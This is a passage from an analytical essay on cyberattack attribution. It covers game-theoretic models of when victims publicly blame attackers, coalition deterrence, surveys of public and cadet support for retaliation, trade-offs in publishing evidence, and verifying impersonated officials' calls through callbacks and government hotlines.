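A government that is sure of the culprit may still have good reasons to say nothing. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria in 2007, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such silence with a game in which the attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. Blaming a vulnerable attacker hurts it and benefits the victim, but blaming an invulnerable one only makes the victim look weak. Syria could not punish Israel, so an accusation would only have shown Syria's weakness.

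A victim that does not know which kind of attacker it faces should accuse only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C)

where C is the cost of a failed accusation, g is the gain from a successful one, and n is the cost of staying silent. With C = 4, g = 1 and no cost of silence, the threshold is 80%. If silence costs 1, perhaps because the opposition is calling the government feeble, the threshold falls to 60%. The same arithmetic works if the doubt is about guilt instead of vulnerability, so a government at 69% would hold back in a quiet week and could rationally accuse during a public outcry, on identical evidence. Edwards and colleagues see this kind of pressure in 2016, when the US publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democrats even though President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

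They also conclude that victims rarely benefit from better attribution, though for a different reason than Baliga and colleagues. If the attacker does not mind being blamed, knowing its identity changes nothing, and the victim is better off making attacks less profitable or punishment more painful. The Russian pranksters' hoax calls may be an example. Britain blamed the Russian state for them in 2022, and two years later Russia gave the two men a medal.

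In the game, a state that is bad at attribution and not confident that blame would hurt its rival is likely to be attacked, so it may attack first because it has little to lose. Edwards and colleagues therefore think peace would be more stable if both sides could trace attacks well.

Threats of cyber retaliation are also hard to make credible because, as War on the Rocks points out, cyber weapons, unlike missiles, often lose their value once revealed, since the other side patches the weakness. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender that can talk about its ability to retaliate but can attribute attacks only imperfectly. In some equilibria vague signals deter the attacker, but in another the defender benefits from signals that lead the attacker to attack more. Baliga and colleagues rule out one possible reason for this by assuming that a defender always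 prefers not being attacked to being attacked and retaliating successfully.

Deterrence is harder when several countries must agree on a response, because each has to be convinced. In the model in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), an adversary attacks a coalition if the chance of a response is below B / (B + C), where B is its benefit from the attack and C is its loss from a response. If B and C are equal, the coalition has to respond more than half the time to deter it.

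Suppose a coalition has five members, and each independently has an 80% chance of being convinced by the evidence against a guilty state. If they must agree unanimously, they respond 33% of the time, which is too rarely to deter, compared with 94% under majority voting. But if each member also has a 20% chance of believing a false accusation, a majority punishes an innocent state about 6% of the time, while a unanimous coalition almost never does. The EU requires unanimity for sanctions, but its members share much of their intelligence, so one convincing forgery could mislead them all.

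### What the public and future officers would support

Leaders also have to consider what voters will accept. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios in which a foreign state had probably attacked the US. In one scenario, intelligence agencies might be 70% certain that China was responsible, and in the other, 40% certain that it was Britain. The scenarios also varied the means of retaliation and the chance of escalation. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the researchers estimated that a government needs to be about 60% certain to have public support.

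At 50% certainty, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. This may not be prejudice, because a mistaken attack on an ally would do more damage, which justifies requiring more certainty. But some respondents may have counted their suspicion of China twice, since the 50% should already have included everything the agencies knew. Whether a country was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. A forger who wanted to provoke American retaliation would therefore do best to frame a rival, as Baliga and colleagues' model also predicts.

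Other surveys have found the public fairly restrained. Kreps and Schneider surveyed about 1,000 Americans for a 2019 study, and many would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an airstrike (Marks, 2019, *The Cybersecurity 202*). Leal and Musgrave found that Americans wanted harsher responses as the harm increased. Deaths provoked the most drastic choices, and according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), so did billions of dollars in economic damage. People were also readier to retaliate against a state or a terrorist organisation than against unaffiliated individuals.

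In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed people closer to the decision to retaliate, 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They asked the cadets to imagine an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either armed or digital, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing to a military strike on a state.

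| Result | Share of cadets |
|---|---|
| Escalated after a cyberattack | 40.7% |
| Escalated after an armed attack | 5.0% |
| Escalated after an attack by the Iranian army | 13.5% |
| Escalated after an attack by insurgents | 27.5% |
| Chose a military strike on Iran after an attack by its army | 27% |
| Chose a military strike on Iran after an attack by insurgents it sponsored | 7% |

Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from digital to armed force or from targeting the proxy to targeting its sponsor. This definition explains part of the gap between the first two rows, because a cadet responding to an armed attack by a state cannot escalate in either way. To allow for this, Sukin and Hedgecock compared the results with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with the 43% expected from random choice.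 After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with an expected 29%.

Deniable attacks thus made escalation more likely but kept it mild. The 7% figure matters most because 71% of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. Most preferred to punish the insurgents, whom they could name. One cadet wrote that the US could not prove the Iranian backing and "would be seen as 'in the wrong'" if it attacked Iran.

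Some cadets in the experiment also guessed at a sponsor when none was named. Of the 245 who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 104 thought the insurgents had none. Among the rest, 44 named Iran, 29 China, 20 Russia and 9 Somalia. The cadets had no evidence for these guesses, but the survey had already asked their opinion of Iran, which may have brought it to mind. Only 8% of the 245 wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected.

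A flat denial may calm people even when nobody doubts who the culprit is. *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* documents three experiments on this question, the first with 954 people. The question in its subtitle, why such thinly denied actions avoid escalation, presupposes the calming effect. However, an earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference between denying an obvious action and admitting it. If the effect is real, a state accused of an impersonation has good reason to call the evidence fake, because the denial may soften the response even if nobody believes it.

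Wargames come closer to real decisions because players have to argue with one another and face the consequences of their choices. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players in which some teams had a secret means of hacking the enemy's nuclear command system and some had a weakness in their own. Uncertainty about the weakness did not lead players to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because teams that trusted their hacking tool planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

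If the same holds for recordings, a commander who is certain that a forgery is genuine is more dangerous than one who suspects every recording. The 2023 game does not settle this because it dealt with hacked systems, not recordings. Researchers could test it by giving some teams a genuine intercept and others a cloned one, telling only some teams that cloning was possible, and recording, before each team acted, how sure it was that its intercept was genuine.

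### How much evidence to publish

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the US, China and Russia, agreed in a UN report that after an incident states should "consider all relevant information, including the larger context of the event", and that they should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. The General Assembly then called on all countries to be guided by the report. These norms are voluntary, and a government can consider all relevant information without showing its evidence to anybody. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the basis for an attribution.

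Governments have practical reasons to keep their evidence secret. Sukin and Hedgecock note that publishing it can draw attention to unpatched weaknesses or reveal how the victim detected the attack. The US faced this problem in December 2014, when the FBI blamed North Korea for the hack of Sony Pictures. According to Edwards and colleagues, outside experts doubted the finding until more evidence came out. The New York Times then reported that American intelligence had penetrated North Korean networks before the attack. The report explained the government's confidence, but it also gave North Korea reason to look for the intruders.

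The same conflict arose on 3 February 2022, when the US said that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invasion. Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for evidence. Price answered that the declassified information he had just given was the evidence, and that the government had to protect its sources. Russia invaded three weeks later. The investigative group Bellingcat then examined footage of a supposed Ukrainian roadside bombing and found that one of the bodies seemed to have been through an autopsy. This fits the American warning well, but it does not prove that the footage came from the plan Price described.

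Other countries also make accusations that outsiders can't check. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin offered rewards for three people they called agents of the US National Security Agency, accusing them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games there two months earlier. The police published little evidence linking the three to the attacks. A government protecting a real source can publish the same statement as a dishonest one that has no source, so readers have to go by each government's record. Unsupported accusations by democracies also make it harder to object when other governments make them.

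Joint statements are one partial remedy, because several governments put their reputations behind the finding, but those governments may not all make the same accusation. On 19 July 2021 the US said with a high degree of confidence that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security had exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. The EU said only that the hackers had operated from Chinese territory, and NATO acknowledged its members' statements without making the accusation itself. Headlines describing a united front were right that the governments had acted together diplomatically, but wrong to imply that they agreed on who was responsible. A long list of signatories is also weak evidence if most of them relied on one country's intelligence.

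A government can also publish technical traces and keep its intercepts secret, or leave publication to a security firm that reached the same conclusion independently. In 2017 researchers at RAND proposed an international attribution consortium without government members, so that people could accept its findings without having to trust any state. Such a body could examine malware or a fake video, but it would have no intercepts or human sources, so it would often be unable to name a sponsor.

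Synthetic media makes publishing evidence less useful than it was in 2014. A recording of the culprits is the most persuasive evidence a government can release, but the accused state can now claim that AI generated it. To rebut that claim, the government would have to explain how it obtained the recording, which is usually the secret it most wants to keep.

### Asking the other side

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The newspaper Dawn reported that the alert lasted about a day, until American diplomats had checked with Mukherjee, who denied making the call. A year later Dawn identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison. The call involved no state planning or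 voice-altering software, but it brought two nuclear powers closer to a clash than any documented deepfake has.

Pakistan could have settled the matter quickly by calling Mukherjee back on a number it already knew was his. Calling back works even against a perfect voice clone, because the impostor does not control the real official's phone. The hotline between Washington and Moscow offers similar protection. It has carried only encrypted written messages since 1963, so its users rely on the security of the link rather than on recognising a voice.

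Governments now have several channels for contacting each other about cyber incidents. The US and Russia agreed in 2013 to use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for this purpose, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. In 2024 the UN opened a directory of contact points that helps governments find the right official in another country before an emergency. Axios reported that in September 2026 the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents.

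A communication channel between governments works only if the other side answers. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

The caller's question matters just as much. "Did your minister really say this?" is useful because a state whose minister has been impersonated usually wants to say so and can offer proof that he was elsewhere. "Did you order this?" is much less useful because guilty and innocent governments will both say no. If the US and China treat impersonations as AI incidents, their new channel could help establish within minutes that a threatening call was false, but it would help far less in finding out who made it.
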